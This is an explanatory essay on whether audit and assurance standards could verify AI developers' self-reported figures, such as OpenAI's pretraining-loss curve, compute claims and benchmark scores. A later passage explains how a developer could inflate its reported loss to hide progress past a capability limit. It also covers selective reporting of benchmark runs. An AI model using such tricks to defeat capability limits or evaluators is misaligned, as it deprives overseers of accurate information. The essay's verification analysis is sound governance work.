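# Can audit and assurance methods verify the capability and safety figures that AI developers report about themselves?

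## Self-reported figures and how assurance engagements work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish numbers about their own systems, such as how much computation went into a model, how it scored on a test, how often it refused a dangerous request, and how much faster research goes with AI help. Many of these are self-reported aggregate figures, meaning totals, rates, averages or scores that a company publishes about itself and that outsiders cannot recompute from public data. Accountants have long checked similar numbers, such as a company's revenue, which is also a total based on private records. They call this work assurance. In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and gives a written conclusion on information that someone has prepared for others to rely on. The most familiar example is the audit of financial statements, but accountants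 also give assurance on largely nonfinancial matters, such as greenhouse gas emissions and compliance with laws.

### A figure that outsiders cannot recompute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss. When a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a text of N tokens the log-perplexity is

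L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came at position i. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a later model at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%.

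Other people soon began to rely on these numbers. On the day they appeared, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as evidence that pretraining still yields gains. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

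Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes a further proposal by Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each lab could adopt common limits based partly on loss, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. A lab that reported a higher loss than it had measured could then appear to be short of a limit it had already reached.

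Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute the curve, because outsiders have neither the test text nor the base models. Cotra and colleagues note that the test text is a fixed held-out dataset from OpenAI's own codebase, which means that OpenAI keeps it apart from the training data. The base models are the models after pretraining and before the further training that makes them into products, and one point on the curve belongs to a model that OpenAI had not released at all. Small errors would also matter, since an error of 0.02 in one model's value equals about eleven months of progress at the pace before 2026, or nearly seven weeks at the pace since.

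To rely on the curve, a reader would need to know whether OpenAI scored every model on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, and whether near copies of that text were in the later models' training data. The reader would also need to know whether the 13 models on the chart are all the base models that OpenAI trained in those years or a selection, and whether each plotted value matches the log of the run that produced it.

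The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) gives a more general list in *Supplement A Credibility and Trust Model and Background and Contextual Information*. It names four things that make a non-financial report credible: a sound and transparent reporting framework, strong governance over how the company prepares the report, consistency with whatever else the reader knows, and reports from independent outsiders. For the loss curve, readers can judge only consistency for themselves, at least roughly. Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But that figure is also self-reported and describes other models, so OpenAI's numbers could be wrong even if Anthropic's were accurate. The remaining questions are about OpenAI's private records, and a reader can settle them only by trusting OpenAI or someone who has examined those records.

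### Three conditions of checkability

If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and reports its score on a public test, anyone can download the weights and the test and check the score. Assurance adds little in such a case beyond saving people that work.

Someone with private access could verify other figures, such as the loss curve, provided that OpenAI has kept the models, the dataset and the logs. Another example is a claim by Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, about training compute. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs, or basic steps of arithmetic) to train, and often far less. Checking this would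 require Anthropic's computing records and a complete list of the models, since the claim is about most of them.

Reviewers do sometimes get this kind of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a February 2026 report in which Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark every place where its own conclusions relied on evidence readers could not see.

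There are also figures that nobody, including the company, can check. Sometimes the records never existed. If no one logged which chips ran which job, a practitioner cannot recover that information a year later. In other cases the quantity has not been defined, as with the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the fair point that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect and that direct evidence has to come from within AI companies, but access to that evidence would not be enough. Measuring a speed-up means comparing the research that took place with the research that would have taken place without AI. Until someone defines a unit of research and a way to estimate the missing baseline, two people with complete access could arrive at different numbers without either making a mistake.

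These failures have different remedies. A company can define a vague quantity later and recalculate it from old records, if those records contain the data the definition requires. A company that never kept the records can only start keeping them, which helps only with future figures.

The set of people who can check a figure can also change. OpenAI could let anyone check its curve by releasing the base models and the test text, or make checking impossible by deleting them. Commercial interest tends to keep such figures between these extremes, where only some people can check them. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing the measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Assurance methods are useful mainly for figures that only some people can check.

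### Verifiability

Under the *Conceptual Framework* of the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards companies use in many countries, a figure is verifiable if several independent observers who know the subject could reach a consensus that it faithfully represents what it purports to represent, even if they still differed on some points. The observers need not all compute the same number, and they can also verify a range of possible amounts and the associated probabilities.

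Direct verification means observing the thing itself, as in the framework's example of counting cash. Indirect verification means checking the inputs to a formula and recalculating the output by the same method. The framework's example is inventory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at $20 and later another 100 at $30, then sells 120. If the shop assumes that the oldest lamps sell first, the remaining 80 are worth $2,400. If it uses the average cost of $25, they are worth $2,000. An auditor can confirm either value, given the shop's method, by counting the lamps, reading the invoices and repeating the calculation, but this doesn't establish which method is better.

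Someone with access could verify the loss OpenAI reported for GPT-4 directly, by running the base model on the held-out code and measuring its loss. They could also verify it indirectly, by confirming that the stored probabilities for each token came from the right model and text, then repeating the averaging. Training compute can usually be verified only indirectly, because the computation is over by the time anyone asks about it.

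The IFRS Foundation accepts that forward-looking information may not be verifiable until a future period, if at all, and asks companies to disclose the assumptions and methods behind it so that users can decide whether to use it. Alongside the measurements in the post, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. A practitioner could confirm every measured point on the curve but could report only the assumptions behind that prediction.

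The framework also ranks verifiability below relevance and faithful representation. Verifiability makes information with both qualities more useful, but it cannot make up for the lack of either. For example, even a flawless check of the pretraining loss curve would leave out whatever the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, had added. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

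### Why outside checking arose

Outside checking of company accounts arose because the people who own a large company are mostly not the people who run it. Managers spend the shareholders' money, keep the records and report the results, so they know more than the owners do and have an interest in how the report looks. Accountants call the managers' responsibility for the company's resources stewardship. The IFRS Foundation says that one purpose of financial statements is to help readers assess stewardship, and IAS Plus' summary of the same framework, *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting 2018*, explains that investors and lenders need to know how effectively and efficiently management has used those resources. Investors and lenders cannot all inspect the records themselves, so an independent person does it for them. Readers of an AI developer's figures are in much the same position,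 except that many of them (rival labs, regulators, the public) own no part of the company and have no vote on who does the checking.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the rules for assurance on anything other than past financial information. A later national edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015, updated 2022), has the same definitions. The framework that the IAASB issued with the standard lists five elements of any assurance engagement: three parties, an underlying subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

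The parties to an assurance engagement are the responsible party, who answers for what is being measured; the practitioner; and the intended users, who will use the result to make decisions. For the loss curve, the responsible party is OpenAI, and the practitioner would be an outside firm or evaluator. The intended users are harder to name, since anyone can read a public post. In such cases the IAASB allows the practitioner to limit the users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. Here those might be the other labs that would adopt limits based on loss, and any government interested in those limits. OpenAI can be one of the users but not the only one. The practitioner cannot be a user, the responsible party, or the party that commissions the work.

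The IAASB distinguishes the underlying subject matter, which is the phenomenon being measured, from the subject matter information, which is the result of measuring it. In OpenAI's case, the phenomenon is how well certain base models predict certain code, and the information is the set of values from 0.99 downwards. The subject matter must be identifiable and consistently measurable, which limits what a practitioner could sign. Pachocki's post is about perplexity and intelligence, but only perplexity has a formula, so an assurance conclusion would cover the log-perplexity values but not the post's argument about intelligence, which builds on them.

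Criteria are the rules of measurement. For log-perplexity, they would specify the dataset, how to split text into tokens, how much preceding text the model sees and which saved version of each model to use. For McCandlish's claim, they would have to specify, among other things, whether reinforcement learning and abandoned runs count towards the total. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and to be available to users so that they can understand how the company measured its figures. OpenAI's secret dataset could be treated as evidence or as part of the criteria. If it is evidence, it can stay private, as a company's invoices do. If it is part of the criteria, readers need at least enough of a description to understand what a loss of 0.76 on that dataset means.

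The practitioner needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. More evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality. The IAASB ordinarily expects evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive. Evidence for the loss curve might include the stored models, the logs of the test runs and the code that computed the averages. A signed statement from OpenAI's managers that the values are right would also belong in the file, but it could only support the other evidence.

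The last element is a written report, which identifies the criteria and the level of assurance, summarises the work, describes any significant limitations of the measurement and states the conclusion. Under the IAASB's standard, practitioners may give a conclusion orally or as a symbol only if a written report is readily available alongside it. A "verified" badge next to a chart would therefore not meet the standard without that report.

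### Attestation and direct engagements

There are two types of assurance engagement, which differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, usually the company, measures the subject matter against the criteria. The practitioner then concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions big enough to affect users' decisions. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring and presents the result with the assurance report. A company cannot later turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by attaching a statement accepting responsibility for the practitioner's numbers.

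Both arrangements have counterparts in AI. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is structured like an attestation engagement, since Anthropic made the assessment and METR examined it. METR's benchmark of how long a task a model can complete is structured like a direct engagement, since METR does the measuring itself. Anthropic cites METR's finding from this benchmark that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. These structural similarities don't show whether METR's procedures would meet the IAASB's standards.

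The accountants' rules are much better developed for attestation engagements than for direct ones. The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013) describes a 2011 draft that covered both. The board received 57 comment letters. Public sector respondents complained that some of the concepts did not fit direct engagements, and others asked how practitioners could be independent of a number they had produced themselves, perhaps using criteria they had helped to choose. After trying to repair the draft, the board decided to write the standard for attestation engagements only. Practitioners may apply it to direct engagements if they adapt and supplement it, but the board declined to require this. It left independence to the profession's code of ethics. It is natural for an AI evaluator to run its own tests on a model, but the standard offers less guidance for this than for examining the developer's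 results.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

Engagements also differ in how much confidence the practitioner aims for. The IAASB defines the levels by engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the figure is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. The user gets a high degree of confidence, but not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and rely on judgement. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less and accepts more risk, but must still plan for a meaningful level of assurance, which the IAASB explains as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can lie anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so the practitioner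 has to describe the procedures in the report.

The form of the conclusion shows which level of assurance a report gives. A reasonable assurance conclusion is positive, as in the IAASB's specimen "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", followed by the name of the law. In a limited assurance conclusion, the practitioner writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity broke the law. For the loss curve, the positive form would be an opinion that OpenAI had properly prepared the 13 values under the stated criteria. The negative form would mean that a practitioner had made limited checks and found no reason to think the values were improperly prepared, and the assurance it gave would depend on those checks.

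Agreed-upon procedures engagements resemble assurance engagements but provide no assurance. The client, sometimes with other interested parties, agrees with the practitioner on a list of procedures. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, OpenAI might ask a firm to recompute the averages in 13 log files and compare them with the published values, and the firm might report that all 13 matched. That finding would be accurate and of some use, but the firm would not have been responsible for deciding whether those were the right procedures. It would also have given no view on whether the files were complete, whether they came from the models named on the chart, or whether any other files had been left out. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what work is necessary and may have to do more if something unexpected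 turns up.

### Preconditions, and what happens when one fails

Before accepting an engagement, a practitioner must be independent and competent and must establish that certain preconditions hold. The table lists these preconditions and what each would involve for OpenAI's loss figures.

| Precondition | For the loss figures |
|---|---|
| The parties have suitable roles | OpenAI accepts responsibility for the models and has its own sound basis for the figures |
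| The underlying subject matter is appropriate | A tester can identify each base model and measure it consistently |
| The criteria are suitable | Rules fix the dataset, the tokens and the version of each model |
| The criteria are available to users | Readers can find out what those rules are |
| The practitioner expects to obtain the evidence | OpenAI still has the models, dataset and logs, and will open them |
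| The conclusion will be in a written report | The practitioner can publish or hand over a signed document |
| The engagement has a rational purpose | Users need the conclusion, and the scope does not leave out what they care about |

If a precondition fails, the practitioner first raises it with the party commissioning the work. If they cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must refuse the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Even then, the engagement does not comply with the standard, and the report must not mention the standard. The same rule applies if the commissioning party sets terms so restrictive that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion. An auditor would probably have to refuse a developer that offered access to its charts but none of its logs.

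If the problem emerges after the work has begun, the practitioner has to decide whether it can be resolved, whether to continue, and how to tell the users. If the criteria turn out to be unsuitable, the practitioner considers withdrawing. A practitioner who continues cannot give a clean conclusion and must choose a qualified one (fair "except for" some matter), an adverse one (the figure is not fairly stated) or a disclaimer (no conclusion). A similar choice arises when the practitioner cannot obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, which the IAASB calls a scope limitation. The cause may be innocent, such as an accident that destroyed the documents or a process that finished before the practitioner was appointed. There is no scope limitation if another procedure supplies enough evidence. Otherwise, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw.

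The IAASB does not allow a practitioner to change a reasonable assurance engagement to a limited one because they could not obtain the evidence for reasonable assurance. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other, so a vaguely defined research speed-up would fail this precondition at both levels.

The commissioning party can still find or develop better criteria, ask for agreed-upon procedures and accept that the report will contain no conclusion, or narrow the claim to a part that meets the preconditions. For example, if OpenAI had kept complete records for only eight of its 13 models, a practitioner might accept an engagement on those eight, and might need to explain in the report that the engagement did not cover the whole curve. The IAASB suggests asking, before anyone agrees to a narrower claim, whether the company is leaving out something more significant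 that went less well.

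## When an evaluation score is defined well enough to check

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI models, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of them that a model gets right. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 71% on a programming benchmark. To check the number, a practitioner has to know which edition of the tasks and which version of the model the developer used, how many attempts the model had at each task, and who or what marked the answers. These rules are the criteria, and the practitioner must judge whether they are suitable before accepting the work.

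### The five characteristics of suitable criteria

The IAASB defines suitable criteria by five characteristics:

- Relevance: the resulting information helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: the information leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
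- Neutrality: the information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the information.

How much each one counts is a matter of professional judgement, and criteria that suit one purpose may not suit another.

For a benchmark score, reliability requires the most documentation. The criteria must specify the benchmark's edition, because benchmark makers correct and replace tasks. They must also specify the prompts, the tools the model may use (such as a search engine), the limits on time and computation, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. Because a developer can update a model without changing its name, the criteria must also identify the snapshot, or saved version of the model. If any of these are left unspecified, two careful evaluators can get different scores.

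Grading needs rules too, and the official rules may be faulty. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, according to Understanding AI, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% a year later. A practitioner could confirm both scores against the official answers, but the 1.5-point difference would be weak evidence that the newer model knew more, because it is much smaller than the share of faulty questions.

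The number of attempts is mainly a matter of completeness. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, and automatic tests decide whether each answer works. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts would solve. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

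pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. If 20 out of 200 attempts pass, then pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Real scores can move just as much. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, according to mlx.void.app's *Evaluation*. Both figures are correct. Someone who wants a programming assistant that gets things right first time needs the lower one, while someone worried about an attacker who can try a hundred times needs something closer to the higher one. A developer that printed "70%" without the k would mislead the first reader badly.

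A headline can omit this information even when the test has a clear rule. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to "solve" a certain kind of private cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, from end to end. According to the blog post *How good is Mythos?*, this meant completing all 32 steps of the range in at least one of ten attempts. A model that succeeded once would therefore count the same as one that succeeded ten times. Readers could easily take "solve" to mean that the model usually succeeds, so they can understand the claim only if the rule appears next to it.

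Neutrality is at risk when a developer chooses among its own results. If a developer runs the same model ten times and reports the best run, the reported score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance alone, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Criteria can prevent this by requiring the developer to report the average of all runs or to name the run that counts in advance. Developers can also choose among benchmarks. Understanding AI notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores had stopped improving. That is a reasonable explanation, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer dropped a benchmark for that reason or because its latest model did badly on it.

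Contamination threatens a score's relevance. It occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Users generally want to know how the model would do on new problems, and a contaminated score partly measures memory. The criteria can require the developer to search the training data for long passages that also appear in the test and to remove the affected questions. But a training set can favour a test without containing any of its questions. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares how often individual words occur in training data and in benchmarks. Models scored higher when the frequencies matched more closely. A search for copied passages would not detect this similarity, and any two evaluators who ran the search would agree that it found nothing wrong.

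### Ijiri and Jaedicke's measure

Agreement among evaluators is therefore no proof that a score is right. The accounting theorists Yuji Ijiri and Robert Jaedicke separated the two in *Reliability and Objectivity of Accounting Measurements* (1966). Suppose n independent people measure the same thing under the same rules and get x₁, x₂, …, x_n, with a mean of x̄. Ijiri and Jaedicke measured objectivity by the variance of the results:

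V = (1/n) × Σ (x_i − x̄)².

A smaller V means closer agreement. Now let x* be the value that the user takes the figure to represent. They measured reliability by the average squared distance from that value, which equals the variance plus the squared bias:

R = (1/n) × Σ (x_i − x*)² = V + (x̄ − x*)².

A smaller R means a more reliable figure. The IAASB uses "reliable" more narrowly, for criteria that produce a low V. The bias that Ijiri and Jaedicke include in reliability belongs mostly under relevance and neutrality in the IAASB's list.

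Suppose three evaluators run one model on the same public programming test and get 68%, 71% and 74%. The mean is 71 and V is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, so a typical result is about 2.4 points from the mean. A company considering buying the model wants to know how often it would solve new problems of this kind. If the true rate is 61%, the squared bias is 100 and R is 106. The evaluators agree quite well, but about 94% of R comes from an error they all share, perhaps because the model saw some of the problems in training. Stricter rules about prompts and tools might bring all three results to exactly 71%, which would reduce V to zero but R only to 100.

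Suppose instead that each evaluator writes new problems. Their tests differ in difficulty, and the evaluators get scores of 56%, 61% and 69%. The mean is 62% and V is about 28.7, nearly five times the earlier value. But the bias is only one point, so R is about 29.7, less than a third of its earlier value, and someone who compared the two measures only on agreement would choose the worse one.

In practice nobody knows x*. Reruns give an estimate of V, though only a crude one if there are just three of them. Evidence about bias has to come from elsewhere, such as a fresh set of problems or a study of people using the model. An assurance practitioner has a narrower job, which is to check for misstatements. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported figure and what the criteria would properly give. If the developer in the example reported 71% on the public test and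 disclosed the rules, a practitioner could correctly conclude that the figure was fairly stated, even though a buyer who read it as a success rate on new problems would be wrong by ten points.

### Gaps between developers' scores and outside results

Some gaps between scores come from undisclosed differences in the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, and noted that the two had used different editions of the test, with 180 and 290 problems. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 in December, pointed out that the public model was a different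 one. The two scores could both have been right, but hardly anyone who saw only "o3 on FrontierMath" could have known that they came from different editions of the test, different versions of the model and possibly different set-ups.

Selective reporting is harder to detect because the developer keeps the discarded results to itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. The paper analyses about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

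"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that some companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052.

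They also found large differences in access to data. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. The researchers then trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same site. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Some of this gain might be useful elsewhere, but much of it could come from adapting to one website's visitors.

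Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The site's operators disputed the findings and said any provider could submit as many models for private testing as it wanted. That answers a complaint about unfairness between companies, but someone reading a single published score still needs to know how many variants the developer tested to get it.

Llama 4 also shows why the snapshot matters. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place, for an "experimental" version that it had tuned for conversation. Recalculating that score from the votes would have confirmed it, but the released version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

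### What reperformance would need

The IAASB lists recalculation and reperformance among the procedures a practitioner can use. For a benchmark score, recalculation means averaging the stored marks again, and reperformance means repeating the marking or the whole test. The two procedures need different records, and neither would uncover a discarded run or a contaminated training set. The table shows what each would require.

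| Check | Records needed | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the score | The mark for every task and attempt, including excluded ones | Wrong averages, missing tasks |
| Mark the answers again | Full transcripts, the answer key or tests, and any instructions to a marker | Faulty or lenient grading |
| Run the test again | The model snapshot, test edition, prompts, tools, scaffold, settings and limits | A score that the stated set-up does not produce |
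| Look for discarded runs | Logs of every job that used the test, with dates and model versions | Selection of the best run or variant |
| Look for contamination | The training data, or a searchable index of it, and a rule for what counts as a match | Earlier exposure to the questions |

If a company saves only its final scores, none of these checks are possible. If it keeps the transcripts but deletes the model snapshot, a practitioner can regrade the answers but cannot show that the model would produce similar ones. A practitioner who tests the public product instead must also prove which model is behind it, and cryptographic methods may help with that.

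A rerun will rarely give exactly the same score, so the practitioner should decide in advance how large a difference would be suspicious. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and the model attempts each once and succeeds on 70% on average. If the outcomes are independent, the difference between two runs under the same conditions has a standard deviation of at most √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 percentage points. The standard deviation is smaller if the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. A rerun at 67% would be compatible with a reported 70%, but a rerun at 60% would need an explanation.

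### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The log-perplexity figures that Pachocki published seem to avoid most of these difficulties. The model does not write an answer, so the score involves no grading or random sampling. Two evaluators using the same model, text and method should get almost the same value, which puts V close to zero. Pachocki proposed the measure as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under such limits, a measure that few people outside the field had cared about might determine which models a company may train.

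Even this number needs more than a formula to be defined well enough to check. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions the worry that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This matters because the formula divides by the number of tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 910 and the old tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, giving a loss of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits it into only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96, so it looks worse even though it is just as capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this effect.

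The score also depends on the text used to measure it. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the values refer to OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", so the criteria would have to specify what happens to old values when the dataset changes. The blog also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A model's loss on one kind of text may also not predict its loss on another, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on many kinds of text.

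Better criteria could fix all of that. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Relevance would still be a problem, because loss measures only the first stage of training. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan set pretraining loss beside the AECI, an index of overall capability. The table gives values for four OpenAI models, taken from oaoage's account of the reply, *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

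| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 with almost equal losses. Even if a practitioner had confirmed every loss value to three decimal places, a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model by 12 points.

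The AECI comes from a company with a stake in the debate, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. But OpenAI's own chart supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki's post lists advances outside pretraining as one of four challenges for the proposal. The others are the difficulty of comparing labs, the distance from evaluations that people can act on, and an unknown floor below which loss cannot fall.

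Loss is still a useful measure for some purposes. Du et al. (2024) tested models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted their performance regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. So the same criteria could be relevant for a researcher planning a training run but irrelevant, or at least badly incomplete, for a government that wants to limit what finished models can do.

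A company close to a limit could also make its loss look worse without misreporting anything. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so it gives a probability of zero to any token containing one. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the test makes the log-perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that immediately, but a milder trick would also work. Suppose a company changes its model so that it always gives 5% of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs in the test. The probability of every correct token falls to 0.95 of its earlier value, and the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. At the pace of improvement since February 2026, that hides about four months of progress. The company can then delete the meaningless token to restore the original model.

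A shared dataset would not prevent this. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the public must either rely on the companies' good faith or have competent technical auditors, who would read the training code and data and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might get a worse loss for a legitimate reason, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors with full access could find out what the company had done and still disagree about whether it broke the rules, unless the criteria covered the case.

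Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on perplexity as part of a larger scheme. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the rules over time. According to oaoage, Anthropic also argues that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The company prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That combination would probably be more relevant than loss alone, but it would be harder to check, since the research speed-up in particular still needs a definition.

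### Criteria that a company writes for itself

Immature rules for measuring AI do not make all assurance impossible, because accountants do not need an official standard for every number. The IAASB accepts criteria from laws and expert bodies, but also from scholarly journals, proprietary products and companies that design them for a single report. If a law or a recognised expert body with a transparent process has set the criteria, a practitioner can normally presume that they are suitable, provided they meet the users' needs. The practitioner cannot presume that other criteria are suitable and has to assess them. In every case, the intended users must be able to find out what the criteria are.

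Companies already report many sustainability figures that they define themselves. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, advises practitioners on such cases in its *South African Assurance Engagements Practice Statement (SAAEPS) 1, Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018). How much work practitioners do before accepting an engagement may depend on whether other companies in the industry report the same indicator, and on whether the industry shares an understanding of how to calculate it, even without formal guidance. Benchmark scores meet both conditions fairly well. Even in a young field, a developer could publish two pages of rules that named the benchmark edition, model snapshot and tools, allowed one attempt per task and required the average of five runs, and then ask for assurance that its score followed them.

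Disclosure has limits as a remedy, though. The IAASB does not accept specially designed criteria if they produce information that misleads the intended users, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "Human-level programming" would fail even if a company openly explained why it used the phrase. A practitioner who discovers after accepting the work that the criteria produce a material and pervasive bias should give an adverse conclusion, even if the company followed its own rules perfectly. A footnote saying that a score was the best of 27 would tell readers about the selection, but it would be enough only if they could work out how much the selection had raised the score.

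Two developers could each disclose sensible rules and get a clean opinion, yet still have scores that readers should not rank against each other. For example, oaoage reports that readers can compare the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not the values, because each company measures loss on its own code. Assurance on both curves would not make the values comparable.

It also matters who chooses the criteria. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected the criteria or helped to select them. The board also thinks it desirable for users or the party commissioning the work to acknowledge that specially designed criteria suit the users' purposes. The general public can't easily do either for a benchmark score in a product announcement. This would be much easier for a shared limit on perplexity, because the labs and governments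 relying on the figure could agree on the dataset, the tokenizer correction and the rules against gaming before any measurement. They would also have to decide who settles disputes about those rules. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal does not name an adjudicator.

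## Audit trails and evidence for a training compute figure

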